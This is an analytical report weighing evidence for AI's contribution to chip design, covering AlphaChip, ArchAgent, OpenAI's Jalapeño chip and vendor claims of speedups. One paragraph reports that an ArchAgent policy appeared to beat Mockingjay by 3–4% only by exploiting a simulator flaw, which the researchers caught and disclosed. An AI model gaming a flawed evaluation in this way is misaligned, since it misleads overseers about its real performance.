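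Google's use of AlphaChip in its TPUs shows that the method produces usable layouts for advanced processes, because engineers don't send a layout to the factory unless it meets the timing and manufacturing rules. Rising use over three generations also suggests that the TPU team was content with the results. Markov suggests instead that companies often use their own tools even when they are inferior, and that the blocks may be ones that don't limit the chip's speed, but he has no direct evidence for this. Goldie and colleagues reply that the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and that they worked for a long time to win the team's trust, which makes a purely promotional use unlikely.

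The number of blocks AlphaChip laid out doesn't show how much it improved the chips. Google has not said how many blocks each chip contains, or how much worse the next-best layout for each block would have been. If AlphaChip's layout beat the runner-up by 0.5%, an engineer would be right to choose it, but the chip would barely change. Google also chooses which blocks to use AlphaChip on, so the 25 in Trillium may be the ones that suit it best.

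Google's most informative evidence is a blind test from May 2020, in which Goldie and colleagues compared AlphaChip with human experts and two leading commercial placers on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the anonymous layouts by final quality, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and the other 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If the methods were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as the first would occur by chance in about 1 in 20 such tests, and one as lopsided as the second in about 1 in 2,000.

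AlphaChip probably did beat two commercial tools on TPU blocks in 2020, at least as Google ran them. Goldie and colleagues don't name the tools, because vendors' licences forbid public comparisons, and they don't give settings, computing budgets or margins. AlphaChip tries many placements during a long search and keeps the best. If the commercial tools ran once with default settings, some of AlphaChip's advantage came from the extra attempts. A similar test with equal computing budgets and published margins would do more to settle the dispute than further counts of blocks.

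### A gain is a distance from the comparator

How good AlphaChip's layout of the 45-nanometre BlackParrot design looks depends heavily on the baseline. The layout contains 31% less wire than the one AlphaChip's own untrained network produced, but 15% more than annealing's, 24% more than RePlAce's and 43% more than the commercial tool's. A researcher could accurately report only the first comparison and make the result look like a large advance for AI.

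Researchers can produce weak baselines without being dishonest, because they spend months tuning their own method and perhaps a week on a rival method that they know less well. Annealing looked weak in 2021 partly because the version Google tested lacked moves that Bae and colleagues later added. Human experts are an especially uncertain baseline, since their results depend on skill, time and motivation, which papers rarely report. In the 7-nanometre tests above, the human layout of Ariane used 16% more wire than AlphaChip's, while the human layout of BlackParrot used 27% less.

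*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents a language-model system of the same name that designs replacement policies, which are rules for discarding data from a processor's cache. The paper compares these policies with several others. The simplest common one, LRU, discards the data that has gone unused for longest.

On SPEC 2006, an old and heavily studied set of test programs, the best human policy was Mockingjay, published in 2022, which predicts when the processor will next need each piece of data. With data prefetching on, Mockingjay ran 7.0% faster than LRU. After 18 days, ArchAgent had a policy that ran 8.0% faster than LRU, or 0.9% faster than Mockingjay. Earlier human policies had improved on their predecessors by 1–3%, with shrinking margins, so the agent's gain is about the size expected of a good new paper by human researchers.

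On traces from Google's data centres, Mockingjay ran 9.5% slower than LRU, so the best earlier policy was SHiP, an older and simpler design that ran 2.9% faster than LRU. ArchAgent took two days to find a policy that ran 8.2% faster than LRU. The headline gain of 5.3% is the difference between ArchAgent's result and SHiP's. Gupta and colleagues also report that the policy gains 17.8 percentage points over Mockingjay, but they don't use that figure as their headline.

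The agent probably gained more on the data-centre traces (5.3%) than on SPEC (0.9%) mainly because human researchers had spent years on SPEC, while Gupta and colleagues know of little comparable work on the traces. A gain on a neglected problem is still useful if the problem matters, and an agent that finds one in two days is valuable. But it would be wrong to expect 5.3% wherever chip companies already employ specialists. Companies don't publish the policies in their own processors, so Google's engineers may already have had something better than SHiP.

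In the follow-up, *ArchAgent v2*, Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had the agent design prefetchers, circuits that load data into the cache before the program asks for it. They used the rules and test programs of a 2026 prefetcher championship. The agent examined more than 12,000 candidates within two months. Its best design was 3.8% faster than the organisers' baseline and 0.3% faster than BertiGO, the winning human entry. Its lead over BertiGO was larger on systems with little memory bandwidth, where it beat the baseline by 4.6% and BertiGO beat it by 2.6%. On multi-core systems the agent gained little because simulations were too slow to guide it. A company could adopt BertiGO instead, so the agent's contribution to a new chip would be closer to 0.3% than to 3.8%.

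Gupta and colleagues also claim that ArchAgent worked 3–5 times faster than humans, but this too depends on the baseline. They asked the creators of earlier policies how long development had taken, and compared the answers with the agent's 18 days. The agent started from Mockingjay's source code, so its 18 days don't include the years of human work behind that code. People also still had to check that its design was feasible in hardware.

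All the ArchAgent results are simulator estimates of instructions per clock cycle, with no figures for clock speed or power. In one early experiment, the agent found a flaw in the simulator. Data that the agent's policy did not store vanished, which saved the processor work it would have had to do in reality, so the policy appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3–4%. Gupta and colleagues caught and reported the error. Mockingjay was a strong baseline, so comparing against one was not enough to expose the flaw.

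### What a forecaster should now believe

A reader relying on the 2021 paper would have concluded that AI already designed better floorplans than experts did, in hours instead of months. The part about hours holds up, but that speed doesn't require AI, since Cadence's conventional placer finished each of the nine test cases in under two hours. Engineers spend weeks on floorplans mostly because they wait for results and revise the design, and a faster placer shortens only part of that time.

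For processors like those in the public tests, the best estimate of AlphaChip's gain in placement quality over a good commercial tool is zero or below. For TPU blocks, a small gain is plausible, given the blind test and AlphaChip's growing use. On the generous assumption that AlphaChip cuts power by 3% in blocks that consume half of a TPU's power, the whole chip would use 1.5% less. That equals about 16 days of progress at the 40% a year that Epoch estimates for energy efficiency. The public evidence does not support a larger figure.

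Forecasters who raised their estimate of the chip feedback loop because of the *Nature* paper should therefore reverse most of that increase. They need not become pessimistic about AI in chip design generally, since a reinforcement learning method from 2020 is weak evidence of what language-model agents can do. The ArchAgent results are better evidence, and they suggest gains below 1% where experts have worked hard and around 5% where they haven't. The larger gains would probably shrink as agents and people worked through the neglected problems, whereas the feedback loop depends on gains growing.

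## Results on chips that outsiders cannot examine

Companies report larger gains than ArchAgent's on their own chips. OpenAI says its models improved one circuit in Jalapeño, the AI chip it designed with the chip maker Broadcom, by 56% over a human design. It also says they improved parts of an AMD graphics processor by up to 14%. Jalapeño has also been built as a working chip, which is true of very few academic designs. But the designs of both chips are undisclosed, so nobody outside the companies can repeat the comparisons.

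### Why the files stay secret

A chip company keeps its RTL secret because a competitor could use it to copy years of work. Manufacturers such as TSMC also keep their data confidential, and give customers the process design kit (the files that describe a process's transistors, wires and rules) only under contract. Even if OpenAI published Jalapeño's RTL, a university group couldn't lay it out for TSMC's 3-nanometre process without that kit. Academic groups therefore often work with substitutes, such as the model of a 7-nanometre process that Cheng and colleagues used.

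Licences for chip design tools restrict what customers may publish about them. Goldie and colleagues gave this as their reason for not naming the two commercial placers in their blind test. Cheng and colleagues were still able to publish results for Cadence's placer under its name.

The best training data is also private. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia trains specialised models on its own RTL and documentation, which EDA vendors cannot obtain. So outsiders are least able to check the results of the companies with the strongest engineers and baselines and the most data.

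### What the circuit figures measure

OpenAI gave figures for five parts of Jalapeño at Hot Chips, an annual industry conference, in August 2026. Tom's Hardware lists them all.

| Part of the chip | What it does | Gain over the human baseline | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 multiplier | Multiplies two 16-bit numbers | 56% | Not stated |
| FP4 dot-product block | Multiplies pairs of 4-bit numbers and adds the products | 21% | Not stated |
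| FP32 accumulator | Keeps a running total in 32-bit numbers | 10% | Not stated |
| Matrix unit | Multiplies whole matrices | 10% | Area |
| SIMD unit | Applies one operation to many numbers at once | 8% | Area |

ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which goes through the talk slide by slide, describes the 56% only as a gain in PPA, so the figure could refer to area, power, delay or some combination.

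In November 2026, OpenAI described some of the circuits in more detail but did not repeat the 56% figure from the August talk. One redesigned multiplier in the matrix unit took up about 15% less cell area after synthesis and returned its answer in one clock cycle instead of two. If this is the multiplier from the talk, the 56% may be a reduction in area multiplied by delay, since 0.85 × 0.5 is 0.425, a cut of 57.5%. This is only a guess, but the difference matters because a multiplier 56% smaller would free a lot of silicon. One that is 15% smaller and answers a cycle sooner is a more ordinary improvement, since most multipliers in such chips already start a new calculation every cycle, even when each one takes two.

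The figures for whole units are more useful than those for single circuits. They include the circuits that AI failed to improve, so a company can't inflate them by reporting only its best circuit. But OpenAI chose which units to report, and it gave no figures for the memory system, the on-chip network or the control logic.

Even the unit figures changed between August and November. OpenAI now estimates that its models' changes cut standard-cell area by 13% in the vector unit, presumably the SIMD unit of the August talk, and by 10% in the matrix unit. The 8% reported in August may have been a share of the vector unit's total area, including memories, which the models would not have changed. In that case, standard cells would make up about 60% of the unit.

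OpenAI calls these optimisations "silicon proven". The manufactured chip shows that the redesigned circuits work, but it can't confirm the size of the saving because nobody manufactured the human-designed version.

The biggest unknown is the human design used for comparison. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), humans had already optimised it. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, report that the AI-assisted blocks also had better timing and power than the "initial blocks", and that OpenAI did not state the voltage and temperature behind its figures. An initial block is a weak baseline if its engineers expected to improve it anyway. OpenAI's team also wrote parts of the chip in XLS, an open-source tool that converts higher-level code into RTL. If some of the initial blocks came straight from XLS, the models may have recovered efficiency that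 a specialist writing RTL by hand would have achieved from the start.

### Work per watt

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that measures how fast a system serves requests to a language model. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak throughput. The table gives the tokens (pieces of text) that each chip handled per second per kilowatt. The last column gives tokens per second without dividing by power.

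| Model served | Jalapeño | Nvidia | Jalapeño's lead per watt | Jalapeño's output per package, Nvidia = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 (GB200) | 1.9 times | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 (GB300) | 1.7 times | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 (GB300) | 1.5 times | 0.77 |

OpenAI took the power figure from each package's published rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño drew 550 watts or less in these tests, so its rating understates its efficiency. OpenAI did not publish how much power Nvidia's chips drew, and they may also have run below their ratings. If they drew the same fraction of their rated power as Jalapeño did, the leads in the table would be correct.

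The ratings also exclude the power used by host processors, network switches and other equipment around the chips. Shan and colleagues report that a pair of racks with 128 Jalapeños needs a power supply of roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts for each 700-watt chip. Their own comparison divides throughput by all the power a data centre takes from the grid, and by that measure Jalapeño's result on GPT-OSS was still nearly double the GB200's.

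A GB300 package does more total work than a Jalapeño, by 20% on DeepSeek R1 and 30% on Kimi K2.5 in the table's figures. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* gives a lead of 20–25%. The GB300 package contains two large dies and Jalapeño one. OpenAI prefers to compare work per watt because it is short of electricity for its data centres. That is a good reason for a buyer in that position, but a buyer short of chips would care more about work per package.

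Every system in the table produces one token at a time. Blackwell systems can also use multi-token prediction, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. ServeTheHome reports that Jalapeño's lead over a GB300 on DeepSeek R1 fell from 1.7 times to 1.5 times when the GB300 used this technique. Jalapeño did not yet use it, but OpenAI expects to add it.

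OpenAI's largest ratio comes from an extreme operating point. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño handled about 104 times as many tokens per second per kilowatt as the GB300 when both responded at the GB300's top speed. At that speed the GB300 handles only 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, about 1% of its peak, so almost any system that isn't near its own speed limit there will beat it by a large multiple.

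SemiAnalysis staff watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models' scores on a set of mathematics problems matched those on Nvidia chips. However, OpenAI supplied the performance numbers, and SemiAnalysis did not run its full suite or its newer test of long, many-turn conversations. Outsiders also can't buy a Jalapeño to test. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, OpenAI expects its own demand to absorb the supply for a long time.

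Shan and colleagues also argue that Jalapeño should be compared with Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, instead of Blackwell, because Rubin was already starting to ship. Jalapeño without multi-token prediction produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did with it in the published July results. The two produced almost the same number of tokens per dollar of total cost. Jalapeño does as well as it does on cost partly because OpenAI pays Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's higher one. Both systems were running immature software, so either could move ahead.

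### How much of the lead AI design could explain

Jalapeño differs from Blackwell in several ways that have nothing to do with AI-designed circuits. TSMC makes it on N3P, a 3-nanometre process, while Blackwell uses an older process from the 5-nanometre family. Jalapeño also has HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. This matters because the speed at which a chip can read its memory limits how fast a language model writes its answer. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño has the highest memory bandwidth per watt of the accelerators they compared.

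Jalapeño also only has to run models, so its engineers could leave out hardware needed only for training. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* attributes much of the chip's efficiency to moving data less. The model's parameters stay in place in the arithmetic array while the inputs flow past, as in Google's TPU, and each group of cores has its own nearby slice of memory. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, people made these architectural choices.

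The area savings put a rough upper limit on how much the AI-designed circuits contributed. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* estimates from a photograph that the main die covers about 840 square millimetres, close to the 858 that lithography machines can print in one exposure. The team therefore used the saved space for more computing power. Making each matrix unit 10% smaller leaves room for 11% more units. Even on the generous assumption that all of this became extra work per watt, it would explain about a fifth of the 1.7-fold lead on DeepSeek R1, measured on a logarithmic scale. The process, memory, architecture and software would have to supply the remaining factor of 1.5.

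Nvidia's Rubin offers a fairer test of the arithmetic circuits, because it is also made on N3P. One Rubin die of similar size reaches 17.5 petaFLOP (thousand trillion operations) per second in a 4-bit format, against Jalapeño's 13.4. Rubin draws 900 to 1,150 watts per die, depending on its settings, so it delivers 15 to 19 teraFLOP per second per watt, compared with Jalapeño's 19. OpenAI's AI-assisted circuits therefore roughly match the efficiency of Rubin at its most efficient setting. Nvidia also uses AI in its design work, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of AI, but it shows that OpenAI's circuits have no large advantage.

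The 13.4 petaFLOP figure for Jalapeño is for a revised version of the chip, B0, which was still in the factory in August. The benchmarks ran on the first version, A0. Shan and colleagues report that B0 improves performance per watt by about 25%, which is more than the area savings could have contributed under the generous assumption above. OpenAI has not said whether people or models found those improvements.

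AI did affect the benchmark results directly, through software. OpenAI reports that its models wrote kernels, the small programs that do a chip's heavy calculations, which ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts on selected parts of GPT-OSS. According to Infobae, performance in one test rose from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours. The low starting point means that the first version was barely optimised. These impressive results count as software progress, because better kernels can also speed up chips that people designed, including Nvidia's.

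### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that Jalapeño had gone "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out in just nine months", which it believes is a record for this class of chip. Later, at Hot Chips and in interviews, OpenAI counted the nine months from the first RTL, by which time the team had chosen an architecture.

| Measured from | To | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| First RTL, early 2025 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 9 months |
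| Architecture concept, late 2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | About a year |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | About 16 months |
| Initial architecture | First chips back from the factory, May 2026 | Under 20 months |

The dates mostly fit together. Shan and colleagues supply the tape-out date and the 16 months, ServeTheHome the architecture concept, and Infobae the last row. The early 2025 start comes from counting back nine months, and it agrees with OpenAI's statement that it began using its o3-mini model on the chip then. However, in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says the work started in November 2025, when Shan and colleagues date the tape-out. He may have misspoken or meant a later piece of work.

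Ho compares the nine months with an old norm of 18 months to two years. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum, applies the same 18–24 months to the whole period from concept to tape-out and calls that pace fast. If Futurum's definition is right, Jalapeño took about a year by the same measure, and OpenAI saved 6 to 12 months instead of 9 to 15. Counting from the first hiring, and so including the time to build a team, OpenAI saved 2 to 8 months. Any of these savings would be remarkable for a company's first chip.

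OpenAI designed the accelerator, its memory hierarchy and its network, and Broadcom was mainly responsible for physical design and manufacturing. Infobae puts the average team size at under 100 people, presumably not counting Broadcom's engineers. Tom's Hardware says that Broadcom's extensive reuse of logic across its custom chips can also shorten a project. Futurum adds that Broadcom had spent a decade developing its packaging methods, partly on Google's TPUs, and already had the network switches. Ho says that OpenAI started without "a line of code", which can be true of OpenAI's own RTL even if Broadcom brought tested blocks and methods. Neither company has published a list of what it reused.

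An experienced supplier does not fully explain this, though. Shan and colleagues note that Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer without getting their programmes off the ground. They credit OpenAI's team, spending and pragmatic decisions as well as AI. OpenAI's chip was also a new design, with no old software to support.

Futurum quotes Ho as saying that engineers start hundreds of agents that run verification, timing fixes and area optimisation overnight, read the logs and adjust the settings. This could plausibly save time by shortening the waits between runs, which take up much of verification and physical design. The models also improved during the project, from o3-mini to precursors of GPT-6 Astra that could work directly in Verilog, a common RTL language. The same team might therefore need less than nine months now. Infobae reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed which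 internal models did which tasks, so outsiders can't attribute any time saved to a particular capability.

A tape-out also comes some time before a finished product. A summary line in OpenAI's June announcement described the nine months as "design to production", but SemiAnalysis expects production to increase gradually through 2027, with most of the output near the end of that year, about three years after the first hiring.

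### AMD's processors and Google's circuit

OpenAI's work with AMD is in one respect better evidence than Jalapeño, because it involved a second company that already had a strong design. OpenAI reports a PPA improvement of up to 14% over heavily optimised baselines on AMD's flagship graphics processor. Its model rewrote RTL and used Synopsys tools to verify that each rewrite preserved the block's behaviour. AMD has included some of the changes in a chip sent for manufacturing. OpenAI also says AMD verified single-digit gains on key blocks of its next flagship general-purpose processor.

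AMD's engineers know how good their old blocks were, and they are unlikely to risk a flagship product on changes they thought worthless. But "up to 14%" is the best case, and OpenAI does not define how it combines power, performance and area into one PPA figure. A block with 5% less power, 5% less area and 4% more speed might qualify, and so might one with 14% less area and no other change. The figures come from OpenAI, which has business with AMD, and the blocks remain secret. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that nobody has said whether the models were standard versions of GPT.

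OpenAI also tested its models on two small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, where outsiders could in principle repeat the work. Each model either rewrote the existing core or designed a new one from written requirements, aiming to run more instructions per second. Newer models generally scored higher, and all five did better when they started from the requirements. But OpenAI estimated clock speed with Yosys, an open-source synthesis program, without laying out the circuits. A design could also use up to 16 times the original area, and the new cores could omit features of the old ones. OpenAI acknowledges that tighter area limits and timing measured after physical synthesis would make the test more realistic. The scores show that the models are improving, but they don't measure how much the models would improve a commercial core.

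Google has been unusually open about a smaller example. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the ones that score best. Its developers gave it an already optimised arithmetic circuit from the TPU's matrix unit. It found a rewrite that removed unnecessary bits, TPU engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip.

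The developers' paper also reports that the synthesis software had found the same improvement on its own. The finished chip would therefore have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. Cleaner RTL still has some value, because engineers see the saving earlier. A press report that a language model had improved a TPU circuit would be accurate, but a forecaster would be wrong to infer a gain in hardware performance from it. The public learned of the duplication only because the developers chose to mention it, and other companies' announcements may leave out similar facts.

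### What a count of tape-outs can show

The EDA vendors Cadence and Synopsys cite totals as evidence for their AI tools. Tom's Hardware reports that they announced in 2023 and 2024 that customers had completed hundreds of designs with the tools. Totals that large are good evidence that the tools produce layouts safe enough to manufacture and that many companies trust them.

Counts of chips taped out with AI tools are weak evidence of the size of the benefit. A chip with 50 blocks adds one to the total whether engineers used the AI tool on all 50 or on one. The total also rises if the vendor includes the tool in its standard package and engineers leave it switched on. Trials in which the AI tool did worse than the ordinary flow don't appear, because the company taped out the ordinary layout. Google's counts of TPU blocks that AlphaChip placed have the same weakness.

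Repeat purchases would be stronger evidence, because a company that renews an expensive licence and pays for the extra computing time has probably found the tool worth the cost. But it may value the tool for saving engineers' time, even if PPA is no better than before. No vendor has published how much its customers' AI layouts improved on the best alternative.

### Errors in both directions

The published figures skew high because companies use them for publicity. OpenAI sells the models whose abilities Jalapeño demonstrates and is training a new one, GPT-Synopsys, to operate Synopsys's tools. Ho told reporters that OpenAI wants to use what it learned from the project to improve its commercial models. Companies in this position announce their best circuits and have no reason to announce a project to which the models contributed nothing.

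The published record could be missing some of the best results as well as most of the failures. A chip maker with a method that improves each generation by 10% gains more by keeping it from competitors than by publishing it, especially if it has no AI model to sell. Nvidia may well have results that it hasn't described. AMD's gains on its general-purpose processor became public only because its partner wanted to talk about them, and neither company gave an exact figure.

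The price-performance of chips on the market should eventually reveal both kinds of hidden result, because it covers every chip, whether or not its maker discusses AI. It can't yet, because Epoch's series ends in 2025 and its chips were designed before language-model agents could do much useful RTL work.

A reasonable reading of Jalapeño is that AI made its arithmetic units about 10% smaller than the designs the team started from. If, for illustration, the matrix units fill 30% of the die and the vector units 10%, this saves about 4% of the die. Using that area for more computation would equal roughly five weeks of progress at Epoch's rate of 49% a year. The overall gain would be smaller because performance also depends on memory and other parts.

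Secret gains might justify an estimate for the industry that is perhaps twice as high, though that is a judgement without data. A tenfold adjustment would be hard to defend. If a company's AI tools had cut the power of a whole chip by a third, its product would be clearly ahead of others on the same process, and no such gap separates Jalapeño from Rubin.

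## Claims that AI shortens the design of a chip

A tool that doesn't improve the finished chip can still speed up progress if the chip arrives sooner. In 2026, sellers of design software and several start-ups announced that AI agents had cut design tasks from months or weeks to days. Most of their figures cover only one of a project's many tasks, so the whole project speeds up by much less than the announced figures.

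### What the companies timed

Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* collects the year's main claims, and the table draws on it.

| Claim | Task | Baseline | Who measured it | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence: over 40 times faster | One round of RTL validation | A typical five-week round | Not stated; the agents were in use at Nvidia | 1 June |
| Cadence: up to 10 times | Front-end design and verification tasks | None given | Cadence | 10 February |
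| Altera: about 10 times "in some areas" | Verification effort | None given | Altera, in Cadence's release | 10 February |
| Synopsys: 2 times, up to 5 in select cases | Specification to verified RTL | A team effort of four to six months | Synopsys | 11 March |
| Synopsys: up to 50 times, with 20% more test coverage | Time to validated RTL | Its own flow without agents | Synopsys | 26 July |
| Synopsys: 25–40% less time | Debugging cycle | None given | Synopsys, in early evaluations; AMD is evaluating | 27 July |
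| Fujitsu: 10–30% more productive | Writing RTL | None given | Fujitsu, in Synopsys's release | 28 September |
| Siemens: more than 10 times | Measuring the speed and power of standard cells in simulation | None given | Siemens | 26 July |
| Empyrean: four weeks to one | One circuit layout task | The earlier four weeks | Its chairman | 9 September |

Every figure comes from a vendor or one of its customers. AMD, the only evaluator Synopsys named in July, has endorsed the tool but has not published an analysis.

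Different baselines explain much of the spread in the claimed gains. In March, Synopsys compared its agents with a team that would need four to six months, and claimed a twofold gain. In July, it compared them with its own software without agents, and claimed a gain of up to fiftyfold. Both figures can be accurate, because the July figure covers validation, which is only part of the work of turning a specification into verified RTL. The March figure is more useful to a forecaster because it covers more of that work and Synopsys said how long the work used to take.

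Cadence's 40-fold figure is plausible for the task it describes. RTL and tests are text, which language models handle well, and a simulator returns a clear pass or fail. The slowest step is often triage, in which an engineer reads the failures and works out which ones matter. Cadence says that each engineer can now have agents run hundreds of simulations and act on the results. Some of the gain may come from longer hours. An engineer works about 200 of the 840 hours in five weeks. An agent working around the clock at the engineer's speed would finish in a little over eight days, about four times as fast. The actual gain from longer hours is probably smaller, since verification teams already run simulations overnight.

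Cadence and Synopsys also rate their agents' autonomy, each on a scale it wrote itself. Both scales run up to Level 5, and neither measures time. Synopsys claims Level 5 for its long-running agents, and Rob Knoth of Cadence told Tom's Hardware that his company's June demonstration was "bounded Level 5 in one domain".

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* reported a cut from "months to days", based on a statement by the start-up's chief product officer, Stelios Diamantidis. Cognichip's system analyses specifications, writes and verifies RTL, and estimates and improves power, performance and area. Engineers still choose the product requirements and the architecture.

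Claims of speedups this large predate language-model agents. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) reported that a program had generated a processor core in about five hours, roughly a thousandth of the time that human designers needed. As support, the paper cites the 190 days that engineers had spent verifying a processor compatible with Intel's 486, which is about 900 times five hours. It therefore seems to compare the time taken to generate one core with the time taken to verify another. A factory received the design in December 2021, to be made with a 65-nanometre process that was already old.

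### From one task to the whole schedule

Suppose a task takes up a share f of a project's schedule and a new tool does it k times faster. The rest of the project still takes 1 − f of the old time, and the task now takes f/k, so:

new time / old time = 1 − f + f/k

Amdahl's law limits the time saved by speeding up one step to that step's share of the schedule. If a validation loop takes 20% of the schedule and becomes 40 times faster, the project takes 1 − 0.20 + 0.005 = 0.805 of its original time. That saves 19.5%, or about 4.7 months on a 24-month project. Cutting the loop's time to zero would save 20%.

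| Share of the schedule (f) | Saving at 2 times | Saving at 10 times | Saving at 40 times | Most it can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 19.5% | 20% |
| 35% | 17.5% | 31.5% | 34.1% | 35% |
| 49% | 24.5% | 44.1% | 47.8% | 49% |

In every row, the share matters far more than whether the speedup is 10 times or 40 times, yet the vendors' headline claims leave it out. The 35% row uses Wang's assumption for verification and debugging. The 49% row uses the average share of project time that participants in the 2026 industry survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group reported for verification of custom chips. The 49% figure is an upper limit for any claim about validation loops, because verification also includes writing the test plan, building the test environment and deciding when to stop.

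The five-week round in Cadence's example is about 5% of a 24-month project, so a team would need four such rounds, one after another, to reach the 20% case. The formula also holds only if nothing else runs at the same time. If the project also needs a three-week layout trial that runs during the five-week validation round, cutting the round to a day saves only two weeks.

The more modest claims can go through the same calculation, again for a 24-month project:

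- **Specification to verified RTL.** Halving four to six months of work saves two to three months, or 8–13% of the schedule. A fivefold gain would save 13–20%.
- **Debugging.** If debugging takes two fifths of verification, an assumption, it fills 14% of the project. A cut of 25–40% then saves 3.5–5.6%, or four to six weeks.
- **Writing RTL.** If this fills 10% of the project, Fujitsu's 10–30% saves 0.9–2.3%, or one to two and a half weeks.

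A forecaster could assume that the tools of 2026 shorten a project by about 10%, with 5–20% as a reasonable range. This estimate is a judgement that takes the companies' figures at face value.

A 10% saving on a two-year project brings one chip to market 2.4 months sooner, and it changes the rate of progress only if it recurs in each generation. Shortening every two-year generation by 10% would raise growth in price-performance from Epoch's 49% a year to about 56%, if each generation started only after the last one ended and still brought the usual improvement. But large chip makers overlap their projects, and the date of the next generation also depends on when the factory's new process and the memory makers' new parts are ready. The main benefit to these companies would be that they could start later and settle the specification closer to launch. That is still valuable for AI chips, because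 the models they run can change several times during a two-year project.

### Why layout, manufacture and testing resist

Agents speed up work that is delayed while a person reads something and decides, but layout is delayed mainly by computing time. According to Knoth, some layout tools need "days to weeks" for a single run, and an agent has to wait for the result as long as an engineer would. An agent can start more runs in parallel, as Cadence's InnoStack agent does, and the team may get a better layout by choosing among them, but this doesn't shorten any of the runs.

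Layout is also harder to score than RTL, which can be checked with pass-or-fail tests. A new layout may be slightly faster than the last one but use slightly more power, and someone has to decide whether that is progress. Vendors had been selling machine learning for layout for several years before agents arrived, so the baseline already includes part of the available gain. Tom's Hardware found few large claims for this stage. Empyrean's fourfold gain covers one layout task, and AheadComputing, a Synopsys customer, said only that the agents help reduce manual effort.

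Using AI in design does not change the 14–20 weeks in the factory or the stress tests on the first samples. Anand Thiruvengadam of Synopsys says companies also keep people at the main approval points.

In an optimistic case based on Wang's shares, agents do all the specification, RTL and verification work ten times faster and all the integration and layout work twice as fast. This shortens the project from 24 months to 10.8. Manufacture and testing still take 7.2 months, two thirds of the new total, and no improvement in design software can bring the project below 7.2 months.

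Errors can erase most or all of the time that AI saves. The 40-fold validation loop in the worked case saved 4.7 months, while a revision that needs new masks adds 3.2 to 4.6 months in the factory on an advanced process. A fast loop that misses one serious bug is therefore little better than a slow loop that catches it. An agent that runs no faster than people but prevents one such revision would save a similar amount of time to the 40-fold loop. Better tests may shorten the schedule more than the speed that vendors advertise.

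### Redwood

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, made the year's largest claim for a complete AI accelerator. Reuters' *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell* (2026) reports that the company wants to make designing custom chips faster and cheaper than it is now, when it takes roughly two years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In August the company presented a low-power accelerator for running AI models in robots and similar devices.

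In *Redwood* (2026), two architects wrote a high-level specification, and an AI system produced everything else in less than two weeks without human help, including the RTL and its tests and proofs, the firmware and the kernels. The tests covered 95% of the planned conditions in each block.

*Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the design runs at 250 MHz on an AMD Versal FPGA, and that a low-power version runs language models with several billion parameters. This is better evidence of correctness than a simulation, because an FPGA runs real software many times faster than a simulator and so exposes faults that appear only after long use.

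The two weeks leave out much of a chip project. They start after the architects have finished the specification and end before layout for a factory, final checks, tape-out, manufacture and testing. Work before layout takes up half of Wang's 24 months. If the same system could do all of that work on a full-size chip in two weeks, a 26-fold gain, the project would still take about 12.5 months. An accelerator for small devices is also easier to design than a data-centre chip.

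The last 10% of coverage is slow to reach, and a design at 95% still has half of it to go. The claim that Architect Labs can change the specification and have the new version verified and running within 48 hours also depends on the FPGA. Engineers can reload an FPGA in minutes, but the same change to a manufactured chip would need new masks and months in the factory.

Architect Labs used measurements from the FPGA to estimate how Redwood would perform on Samsung's 8-nanometre process, the same class of process used for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer module for robots. It estimates 1.75 times the module's throughput at 1.9 times lower power, which it reports as 3.4 times the performance per watt. (The rounded factors multiply to 3.3.) The comparison sets these estimates against measurements of the Nvidia module, and estimates made before routing are usually less reliable than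 those made after it.

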